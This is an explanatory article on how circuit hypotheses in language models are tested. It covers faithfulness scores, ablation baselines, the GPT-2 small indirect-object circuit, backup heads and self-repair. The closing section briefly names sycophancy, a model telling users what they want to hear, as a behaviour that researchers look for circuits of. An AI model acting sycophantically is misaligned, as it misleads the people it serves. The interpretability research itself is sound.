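# Testing circuit hypotheses in neural networks against clean, corrupted and random baselines

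## What a faithfulness score compares

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Much of this work studies language models, which predict the next word in a text. One common kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the circuit (its complement) and measure how much of the behaviour survives. They usually report the result as a percentage, called the faithfulness score. Researchers choose different reference points for 0% and 100%, so the same circuit can get different scores in two papers even if neither contains a mistake.

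### Heads, layers and edges

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total to which every later component adds its output. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The other components, MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, work on each position separately and transform the information already there. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities.

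Researchers treat this machinery as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the most in this way. It has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, also counts the token input and the logits, for a total of 158 nodes. Because the stream is a sum, every component receives the output of every earlier one, and each of these connections is an edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. They look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges, which for this model means a few hundred.

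The circuit hypothesis is that a small subgraph of this kind implements a given behaviour. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give three conditions for an ideal circuit. The circuit alone should perform as well as the whole model, the model without the circuit should lose the ability, and the circuit should contain no edge that could be removed without loss, a property known as minimality. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers usually test whether a set of components is enough, without claiming that it is the smallest such set. Researchers often also claim to know what each component of a circuit computes, and that description could be wrong even if the circuit met all three conditions.

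### Clean inputs, corrupted inputs and ablation

Most of these tests pair a clean input, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted input, which closely matches it except that the information the behaviour needs is missing or different. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model should predict "are", with "The key on the cabinet", after which it should predict "is". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced another much-studied task, indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues corrupt these prompts by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely answers.

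The test covers only what differs between the two prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts picks out components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that indicates only that the answer should be a country, since that holds for both prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

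Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the numbers it outputs, while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. This is simple, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and they point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the usual average. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a set of prompts. The average keeps whatever is constant across those prompts and removes whatever varies. For example, if a head outputs the name that should come next, averaging over prompts with different names keeps the information that a name comes next but removes which name it is. Resample ablation uses the component's value from a run on another prompt, usually the corrupted one. These methods remove different information, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness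 Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the choice of method can change a published circuit's score considerably.

When a circuit consists of edges, the replacement happens inside the sum that each component receives. Hanna and colleagues set the input to a component v to

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

where the sum runs over all earlier components. For each of them, z is its output in the current run and z′ is its output when the model reads the corrupted prompt. The switch i is 1 if the edge from that component to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every switch at 1 the formula gives an ordinary run on the clean prompt, and with every switch at 0 it gives a run on the corrupted prompt. Any circuit lies somewhere between. The value z comes from the run in progress, so if an early component has received partly corrupted input, it passes the damage on even along edges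 that the circuit keeps.

Some researchers instead start from the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations along the circuit's edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to search for the components that distinguish living from non-living things. Miller and colleagues observe that this method lets the clean signal leak out through edges that are not in the circuit. The first procedure, which runs the clean prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit, confines the signal to the circuit and is the stricter test of whether the circuit works alone.

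### Measuring the behaviour

The most common measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer. At zero, the two answers are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on indirect object identification, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because components add to logits directly, and partly because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. They warn, however, that the difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell rather than because the right answer's logit rose, and that a change that breaks the model can cause such a fall.

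Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole set of next-token probabilities. If the full model gives token k the probability P(k) and the circuit gives it Q(k), then

KL = Σ P(k) · log( P(k) / Q(k) )

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets agree exactly and positive otherwise. Khadka turns it into a score by computing 1 − KL / KL(cut), where KL(cut) is the divergence with every edge cut. A score of this form can never exceed 100%, because a circuit that is more confident than the model counts as wrong, just as a less confident one does. Heimersheim and Nanda mention the price, which is that the measure also registers variation that has nothing to do with the task.

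KL divergence and logit difference can give different faithfulness scores for the same circuit. Suppose a model chooses between two words and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the circuit gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the model with every edge cut gives 0.5 each. The circuit recovers 29% of the distance from the cut model to the full one when measured by logit difference, but 53% when measured by KL divergence. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

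### The two formulas

Let m stand for whichever task measure the researchers have chosen, such as logit difference. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, give a pair of scores. The faithfulness score is

F = ( m(circuit only) − m(corrupted) ) / ( m(clean) − m(corrupted) )

and the necessity score is

N = ( m(clean) − m(circuit ablated) ) / ( m(clean) − m(corrupted) ).

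A circuit-only run keeps clean activations in the circuit and uses corrupted ones everywhere else. A circuit-ablated run does the reverse. F is the share of the clean-to-corrupted gap that the circuit recovers alone, and N is the share lost when the circuit is ablated. Some papers instead report the share that remains after ablation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call this "completeness", for which 0 is ideal. It equals 1 − N when both measures use the same clean and corrupted endpoints.

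A circuit can score 100% on F and 0% on N, or the reverse. Logic gates, which Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain a related point, show how. Suppose a researcher proposes component A as the circuit, but A and another component, B, can each produce the behaviour alone, as in an OR gate. A is enough by itself, so F is 100%, but ablating A changes nothing because B still works, so N is 0%. If the behaviour instead needs both components, as in an AND gate, A can't produce it alone, so F is 0%, and ablating A destroys it, so N is 100%. Real models contain both kinds of arrangement, including backup heads that take over when another head fails. A circuit can therefore have a high F even when it leaves out a second route to the behaviour.

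Papers set the pass mark by convention rather than deriving it. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu took that figure from them, as did *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe 80% as the general practice. Papers also differ in when they average. Arora and colleagues average over prompts first, then divide, while the animacy study divides for each pair of prompts and averages the results. With the second method, a pair whose clean and corrupted values are close together has a tiny denominator, so its percentage can be large enough to distort the average.

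### An invented example

In an invented example, a model has a logit difference of 4.0 on the clean prompts and −2.0 on the corrupted ones, where it prefers the wrong answer. With only the proposed circuit intact, the difference is 2.5. The circuit therefore recovers 4.5 of the 6.0 gap between clean and corrupted, so F is 75%. If ablating the circuit lowers the difference to −1.4, the loss is 5.4 out of 6.0, so N is 90%.

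Other researchers leave out the corrupted run and divide the circuit's logit difference by the clean model's, so a logit difference of zero scores 0%. Miller and colleagues use this formula, following Wang and colleagues, and call it logit difference recovered. It gives the same circuit a score of 2.5 / 4.0, or 62.5%. The table gives both scores for several possible runs.

| Run (invented figures) | Logit difference | F, with the corrupted run as 0% | Score with zero as 0% |
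|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit that omits an opposing head | 4.6 | 110% | 115% |
| Clean model | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Proposed circuit | 2.5 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Random circuit of the same size | 0.9 | 48% | 22.5% |
| No preference between the answers | 0.0 | 33% | 0% |
| Corrupted run | −2.0 | 0% | −50% |
| Circuit that favours the wrong answer more strongly | −2.6 | −10% | −65% |

How far the two columns diverge depends on the corruption. When the corrupted prompt leaves the answers about equally likely, as in Hanna and colleagues' version of the Mary and John task, the corrupted run's value is near zero and the formulas give nearly the same result. When the corruption reverses the right answer, as "key" for "keys" does, that value is negative and F is higher for any circuit that falls short of the full model. In the row for no preference, a circuit so damaged that it favors neither answer still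 scores 33% on F, which is the danger that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

The random circuit scores 48%. If it were the 0% point, the proposed circuit would recover 1.6 of the remaining 3.1 in logit difference, or 52%. The same circuit, with the same measured logit difference, therefore scores 75%, 62.5% or 52% depending on the baseline.

Scores above 100% arise because some components make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves one of these out may do better than the complete model. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem, since a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance. In the example, 110% is a worse match to the model than 95% would be. A score below 0% means that the circuit alone does worse than the corrupted run. Rai and colleagues got a score of −0.17, or −17%, when they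 tested a circuit for addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an unrelated task, recalling which object was in which box.

Some software can clip such values to between 0% and 100%, which would make the 110% look like a perfect result. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu leave high values as they are. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports signed scores by default, and it gives no score when the clean and corrupted values are too close together or in the wrong order.

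### Four reference points

The clean model's performance usually defines 100%. Comparing the circuit with the clean model tests whether the circuit does only a small part of the model's work. A circuit might choose the right answer on every prompt and still have a logit difference of 1.0 where the model has 4.0. This shortfall wouldn't show up in accuracy. It does show up in the comparison with the clean model, but only for the prompts in the test and under the chosen ablation.

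The corrupted run usually sets 0%, so that the circuit doesn't get credit for preferences the model would have had anyway. For example, the model may find "Mary" likelier than "John" in almost any sentence. If the corrupted run already has a logit difference of 1.0 for that reason, and the clean run has 4.0, a circuit that reaches 2.5 has recovered 50% of the gap. Measuring from zero would overstate this as 62.5%. How well this correction works depends on the corrupted prompt, and choosing a different corrupted endpoint changes which effect the score measures. The same holds for loss recovered, a version of F that uses prediction loss and takes its 0% from randomly shuffled labels.

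Random circuits test whether any set of edges of the same size would have done as well. Researchers draw many of them, since a single draw may score unusually high or low. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and each circuit ranks above all 100 of its random sets. In Khadka's tests, random subgraphs scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours held out from training, so the 48% in the invented example is far higher than one would expect from a small random circuit.

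Such lopsided results show little more than that the proposed edges were not chosen at random, because small random circuits almost always fail. If a behaviour needs a particular chain of three edges, a random draw of 2% of the edges has about an eight-in-a-million chance of containing the whole chain. Researchers can make the comparison harder by drawing larger random circuits or by requiring them to connect input to output, and Shi and colleagues base their more flexible tests on this choice. Random draws are also a poor way to find out whether a different circuit would score equally well, because they will almost never produce one.

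To check the method itself, researchers can run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this control for interpretability methods in general. If the analysis finds an equally convincing explanation in the untrained network, the original result may come from the architecture, patterns in the input data or the freedom the researchers had in fitting an explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem with several common measures for sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. F works poorly with this control when m is a logit difference, because an untrained network has no real preference for the right answer on either prompt. The clean and corrupted values nearly coincide, so the formula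 divides by a number close to zero. Researchers therefore have to use a measure that does not depend on the network performing the task, such as how closely the proposed explanation reproduces the network's own outputs, whether or not they are correct. They can also randomise only some of the layers, or use a checkpoint from partway through training, to find out how much of a result depends on what the network learned and when.

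## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit for indirect object identification is probably the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues found it by hand in GPT-2 small and reported that it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues later repeated the measurement on the same circuit with small changes of method, and some versions gave scores above 100% while others gave scores below 0%. Other researchers have since run statistical tests on this circuit and used it as the ground truth for evaluating automatic search methods, so much later work depends on what the 87% measured.

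### The task and the circuit

A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, filling them with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. Each template comes in two name orders, labelled with A for the right answer and B for the repeated name. Counting the answer, the prompt above is BABA, and "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for" is ABBA. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

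A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the text, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out most of this procedure, and they sort these heads into seven classes.

| Class | Number of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
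| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
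| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are out of action |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, replaces a head's output with its value on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to a chosen destination. Three heads had a large positive direct effect on the logits, and the researchers called these name movers. To check that the heads copy names, they passed names through each head's weights and looked at which tokens it promoted. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

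They also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on. By patching in activations from altered prompts, they could reverse the signal about where the repeated name stands, the signal about which name it is, or both. The logit difference came out close to

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed. With both reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model therefore relies more on the position of the repeated name than on its identity. This is more specific evidence about the mechanism than a faithfulness score can give, because it concerns what the heads communicate and not only whether they are enough.

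The circuit contains no MLP layers, but Wang and colleagues left all of them running in their tests. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 87% describes how well the 26 heads perform with all of the model's MLP layers intact.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C are intact, and m(M) the average for the full model. Wang and colleagues found m(M) = 3.56 and a gap of 0.46 between the two, so m(C) is 3.10, or 87% of m(M). They used mean ablation, replacing the other heads' activations with their means over "ABC" prompts, which follow the same templates but contain three different names. Means over the ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. They averaged within each template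 so that the grammatical role of each position stayed the same.

Their ratio, m(C) / m(M), has no corrupted term, so 0% means a logit difference of zero. This probably matters little when averaging over many prompts. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if every head's output is replaced with its average over ABC prompts, nothing at the end of the prompt depends on the names in it. Any general preference for one name over another remains, but it cancels out because each name is the wrong answer about as often as the right one. On a single prompt it doesn't cancel, and the ratio can count it as part of the circuit's performance.

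An incomplete circuit could also get a high ratio. Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit of thirteen heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers, and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the model respond to damage in the same way. For a set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

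| m(C without K) − m(M without K) |

If the model has a second route to the answer that the circuit omits, ablating the first route will break the circuit but not the model, and the score will be large. A circuit is complete if the score is small for every set K of ablated heads. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers tested only a sample. They tried ten random sets, then each class of heads, then sets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the score as large as possible.

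The 26-head circuit had small scores on the random sets and the classes, and the naive circuit did clearly worse on both. But the greedy search found sets with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of 3.56 (this percentage is unrelated to the faithfulness figure). The two circuits did about equally badly on this search. One of the sets it found for the larger circuit combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what such sets had in common. The larger circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition.

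The last test was minimality. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which the score

| m(C without K and v) − m(C without K) |

is not negligible. The researchers chose K separately for each head, usually from the head's own class, so that similar heads could not hide its contribution. With the other three S-inhibition heads already gone, removing the fourth (head 10 in layer 8, written 8.10) took the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. The weakest heads were two of the backups, whose removal took it from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's value.

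Because this formula takes an absolute value, some odd cases pass the minimality test. With the other two name movers gone, removing the third, head 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts towards minimality just as a fall would. In a LessWrong forum post, Niels and Iván constructed toy examples of the problem. In one, component A does the whole task, while two others always output −1 and +1 and cancel out. Removing either of these two ruins the result, so the circuit of all three passes the minimality test even though A alone is enough. The circuit of A and the −1 component fails the completeness test but passes once the −1 component is removed, so a circuit can fail this test without missing anything.

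Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

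### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to raise the right name's logit instead. The researchers kept the eight with the largest effect that did not already belong to another class. Four of these behave much like name movers. The other four vary, and one of them attends mainly to the wrong name.

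In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used their own prompts to measure how backup heads take over from name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been limiting the drop.

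The name movers and the backups thus behave much like the two inputs of an OR gate, which undermines tests that remove components. Removing either group alone gives a necessity score that is too low, and adding the two scores does not correct this.

Gong and colleagues propose searching for backup heads by measuring how much each head's effect grows when the name movers are removed. Their ranking separated the eight documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. To test completeness, they then compared how the full model and various circuits respond to losing the name movers. The gap between the model and the circuit was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit, and 0.24 when they added the top eight heads from their own ranking. A cruder method, which picks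 the heads with large effects after the removal, reduced the gap to 0.18, but knocking out those heads had effects much less like those of knocking out the documented backups. A better completeness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right heads.

This compensation is generally called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If the head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next.

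Some of the compensation for an ablated head comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes logits. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling cannot be the main explanation for the backups in this circuit, because the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed.

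The negative name movers also account for part of the apparent repair. These heads normally attend to the right name and push its logit down. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when they received input from name movers that had lost the information about the names, they attended about equally to both names, so they no longer opposed the right one in particular.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that this explains self-repair in general. On their account, backup components do not switch on. They respond to the upstream signal all the time, with a fixed negative slope, so their contribution rises in proportion as the signal falls. An ablation then amounts to a dose of signal removal, and its size depends on the prompt. For a component that an experimenter sets to the value v, the dose scale is

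λ = 2 (midpoint − v) / (partner − clean)

where "clean" is the component's value on the prompt, "partner" its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and "midpoint" the average of the two. The clean value gives λ = 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. Suppose the clean value is 5 and the partner's is 3. Zero ablation then gives λ = −4, far beyond anything the two prompts would produce. Mean ablation lands near 0 on average, but it can land a long way off when the two values are close together.

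Most of the evidence for this rule comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 components followed it. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed it, all with negative slopes. These results count against Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, but three exceptions among ten heads leave the question open for this circuit. Whether or not the rule holds generally, the dose scale shows why repair measurements under zero and mean ablation aren't directly comparable.

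It is also unclear why models have backups. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of one name mover grew as GPT-2 small was trained further on this task, which suggests that training on a task can increase backup capacity.

Repair may cause only limited problems for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher usually only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. Partial repair will seldom hide one of these. It is more likely to hide borderline components, and the risk is also greater in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers.

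### Re-testing the 87%

Miller and colleagues asked how much the score depends on the test. They listed six choices an experimenter has to make and found that seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of them.

| Choice | Some options | Test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Nodes |
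| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, noise | Mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | All, or only those that the hypothesis specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Which set to change | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

The circuit diagram specifies connections as well as heads, but the original test ablated whole heads. Each head in the circuit therefore still sent its output to every later component, including those the diagram does not connect it to. For example, the previous-token heads feed the induction heads in the diagram, but in the test they could also send output directly to the name movers. The 87% was therefore measured on a larger set of connections than Wang and colleagues proposed.

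When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They consider this test the best match to the hypothesis and find the result worrying. A score that high implies that the diagram omits connections that normally reduce the logit difference.

Resample ablation, which used values from single ABC prompts, gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, rather than only outside the specified ones, also consistently lowered the scores. This second result is hard to dismiss as an artefact, because the circuit's heads may contribute to the task at positions that the hypothesis leaves out.

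The score also depended on details of the test that few readers would think to check. It rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average, which was about seven per template in the original test. This is probably because an average over a few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers, and a larger average dilutes them. Prompts in the BABA order also scored higher than prompts in the ABBA order. Testing only one order, or averaging over more prompts, would therefore have given a different score for the same circuit.

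Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a proposed circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. With resample ablation, it was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and promoted a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. This did not refute the original researchers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, but it shows how much the replacement value can affect the result.

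### Averages and single prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the clean model's. Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages. If the clean model had logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit had 3 and 1.5, averaging first would give 90%, while dividing first would give 112.5%, the average of 75% and 150%.

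- The ratio of the means is (3 + 1.5) / (4 + 1), or 90%.
- The mean of the ratios is (75% + 150%) / 2, or 112.5%.

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the two percentages, with each prompt weighted by its clean logit difference. The first prompt gets a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2. The mean of ratios weights them equally, so it is higher when the circuit does relatively better on prompts with a smaller clean logit difference. Both numbers are valid. The ratio of means describes the total logit difference across the set of prompts, and the mean of ratios describes the typical percentage on a prompt, if no clean value is close to zero.

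That condition often fails. If we add a third prompt on which the model is nearly undecided, with a clean value of 0.01, and the circuit's value is 0.5, the ratio for that prompt is 5,000%. The mean of the ratios rises to about 1,742%, while the ratio of the means only moves to 99.8%. Miller and colleagues saw scores in the tens of thousands of percent on real prompts.

Small denominators don't account for all of the variation. The middle half of the prompts, which a few extreme values can hardly affect, still spanned up to 50 percentage points. In the invented pair, 90% looks like a close match, but the circuit reaches 75% of the model's value on one prompt and 150% on the other. If many real prompts are like this, a good average partly reflects errors that cancel. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average. It would also be useful to subtract the model's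 logit difference from the circuit's on each prompt, since this involves no division.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues go further and conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit until someone also chooses the ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. This is difficult to test in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit, so they used models made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The model is never trained, and its algorithm is known exactly.

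Their main example, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs at each position the share of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but it uses only the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. One edge runs directly from the input to the second head, and the head uses only the position of each token from that edge.

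Zero ablation of this edge destroys the position information and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value on another string where the positions are the same. This changes nothing relevant, so under this test the edge does not belong in the circuit. Both answers are correct, even though the model, prompts and algorithm are the same, because the answer depends on the ablation method.

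Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this model and on a second compiled model, which reverses a list. Their answer key contained the edges that matter under zero ablation, but the methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it. None of the methods fully recovered the key. Miller and colleagues replaced it with the edges that matter under resample ablation, and adapted the two methods that had ablated nodes to ablate edges instead. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly, so at least part of the apparent failure had come from the mismatch between the answer key and the search.

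One reply is that the ablation seems to define the task only because the question was vague. Zero ablation is the right choice for finding everything needed to produce the behaviour from scratch, which includes the position information. Resampling is right for finding how the model tells one string from another, which doesn't require that information. Miller and colleagues largely agree. For the indirect-object task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only choose between the names. The choice of prompts for the mean also matters, because a mean over general web text would remove most of the information that a name should come next.

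The reply seems right, and it shows that the choice isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't settle every choice. Mean and resample ablation over the same ABC prompts can be used to answer nearly the same question, how the circuit performs without information about these names, but they gave different scores. Mean ablation passes one averaged activation through the rest of the network, while resample ablation passes many real ones and averages the results. These results can differ because the network is nonlinear. A clear question also doesn't determine how large the averaging set should be.

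### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value on principle. They distinguish two kinds of harm that an ablation can do. It deletes information that the component carried about the prompt, which is the loss the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A resampled activation, for instance, may tell later layers that the prompt was about somebody else. Optimal ablation keeps the deletion and makes the spoofing as small as possible, by replacing the component's output with the constant

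a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(model with the component set to a, intact model)

where the average runs over prompts for the task and the loss, in the circuit experiments, is KL divergence. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they cannot beat the best constant. Resampling from independently drawn prompts amounts to picking constants at random, and the average result of a random pick can't beat the best pick.

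The researchers find a* by gradient descent. When they ablated single heads and MLP layers on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If they are right, most of the damage that the usual methods measure for a single component comes from spoofing.

The choice of ablation also affects how good the hand-found circuit looks. Under the other ablations they tried, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% less loss than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They count this in favour of their method, reasoning that researchers who had studied the mechanism so carefully had probably found the important parts. The argument is somewhat circular if the purpose is to test the manual circuit, since it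 assumes the circuit is roughly right in order to judge the test.

Optimal ablation also has limitations. When the researchers evaluate a whole circuit, they fit the constants to the task with that circuit in place, so the score reflects the circuit's best case and may be partly due to the fitting. A fitted constant can supply whatever is common to all the prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the method is better for studying how the model chooses between names than why it outputs a name at all. The method doesn't stop later heads from compensating, so the backup heads could still take over when the name movers are set to their optimal constants.

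## Refusal and sycophancy circuits: choosing the corrupted baseline

In the indirect-object task, researchers can remove the relevant information by changing a name. No single word carries that information in broader behaviours such as refusal, in which a model declines a request, or sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu looked for circuits for both behaviours in one model. For sycophancy, they tried two corrupted baselines, one that alters a single quantity inside the model and one that changes the instruction in the prompt. The resulting circuits differ so much in size and score that either result is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

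### Noise or matched words

Zhang and Nanda (2023) had already compared two ways of corrupting a prompt in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. The other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". For each, they ran the corrupted prompt, restored some of the clean activations, and measured how far the model recovered the right answer.

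When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with noise to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the effect of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak almost vanished when they used matched words instead. They found a possible reason in the indirect-object circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping names kept this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference with swapped names and 49% with noise. Noise therefore seems to damage the mechanism as well as remove information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend matched words where possible.

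They also compared logit difference with the probability of the right answer. Probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide heads that work against the answer. With swapped names, the right name's probability started at 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One negative name mover lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 they required for a detection. They did detect this head with logit difference. They also detected it with probability when they used noise instead of swapped names, because the right name's probability then started at 0.13 and had more room to fall.

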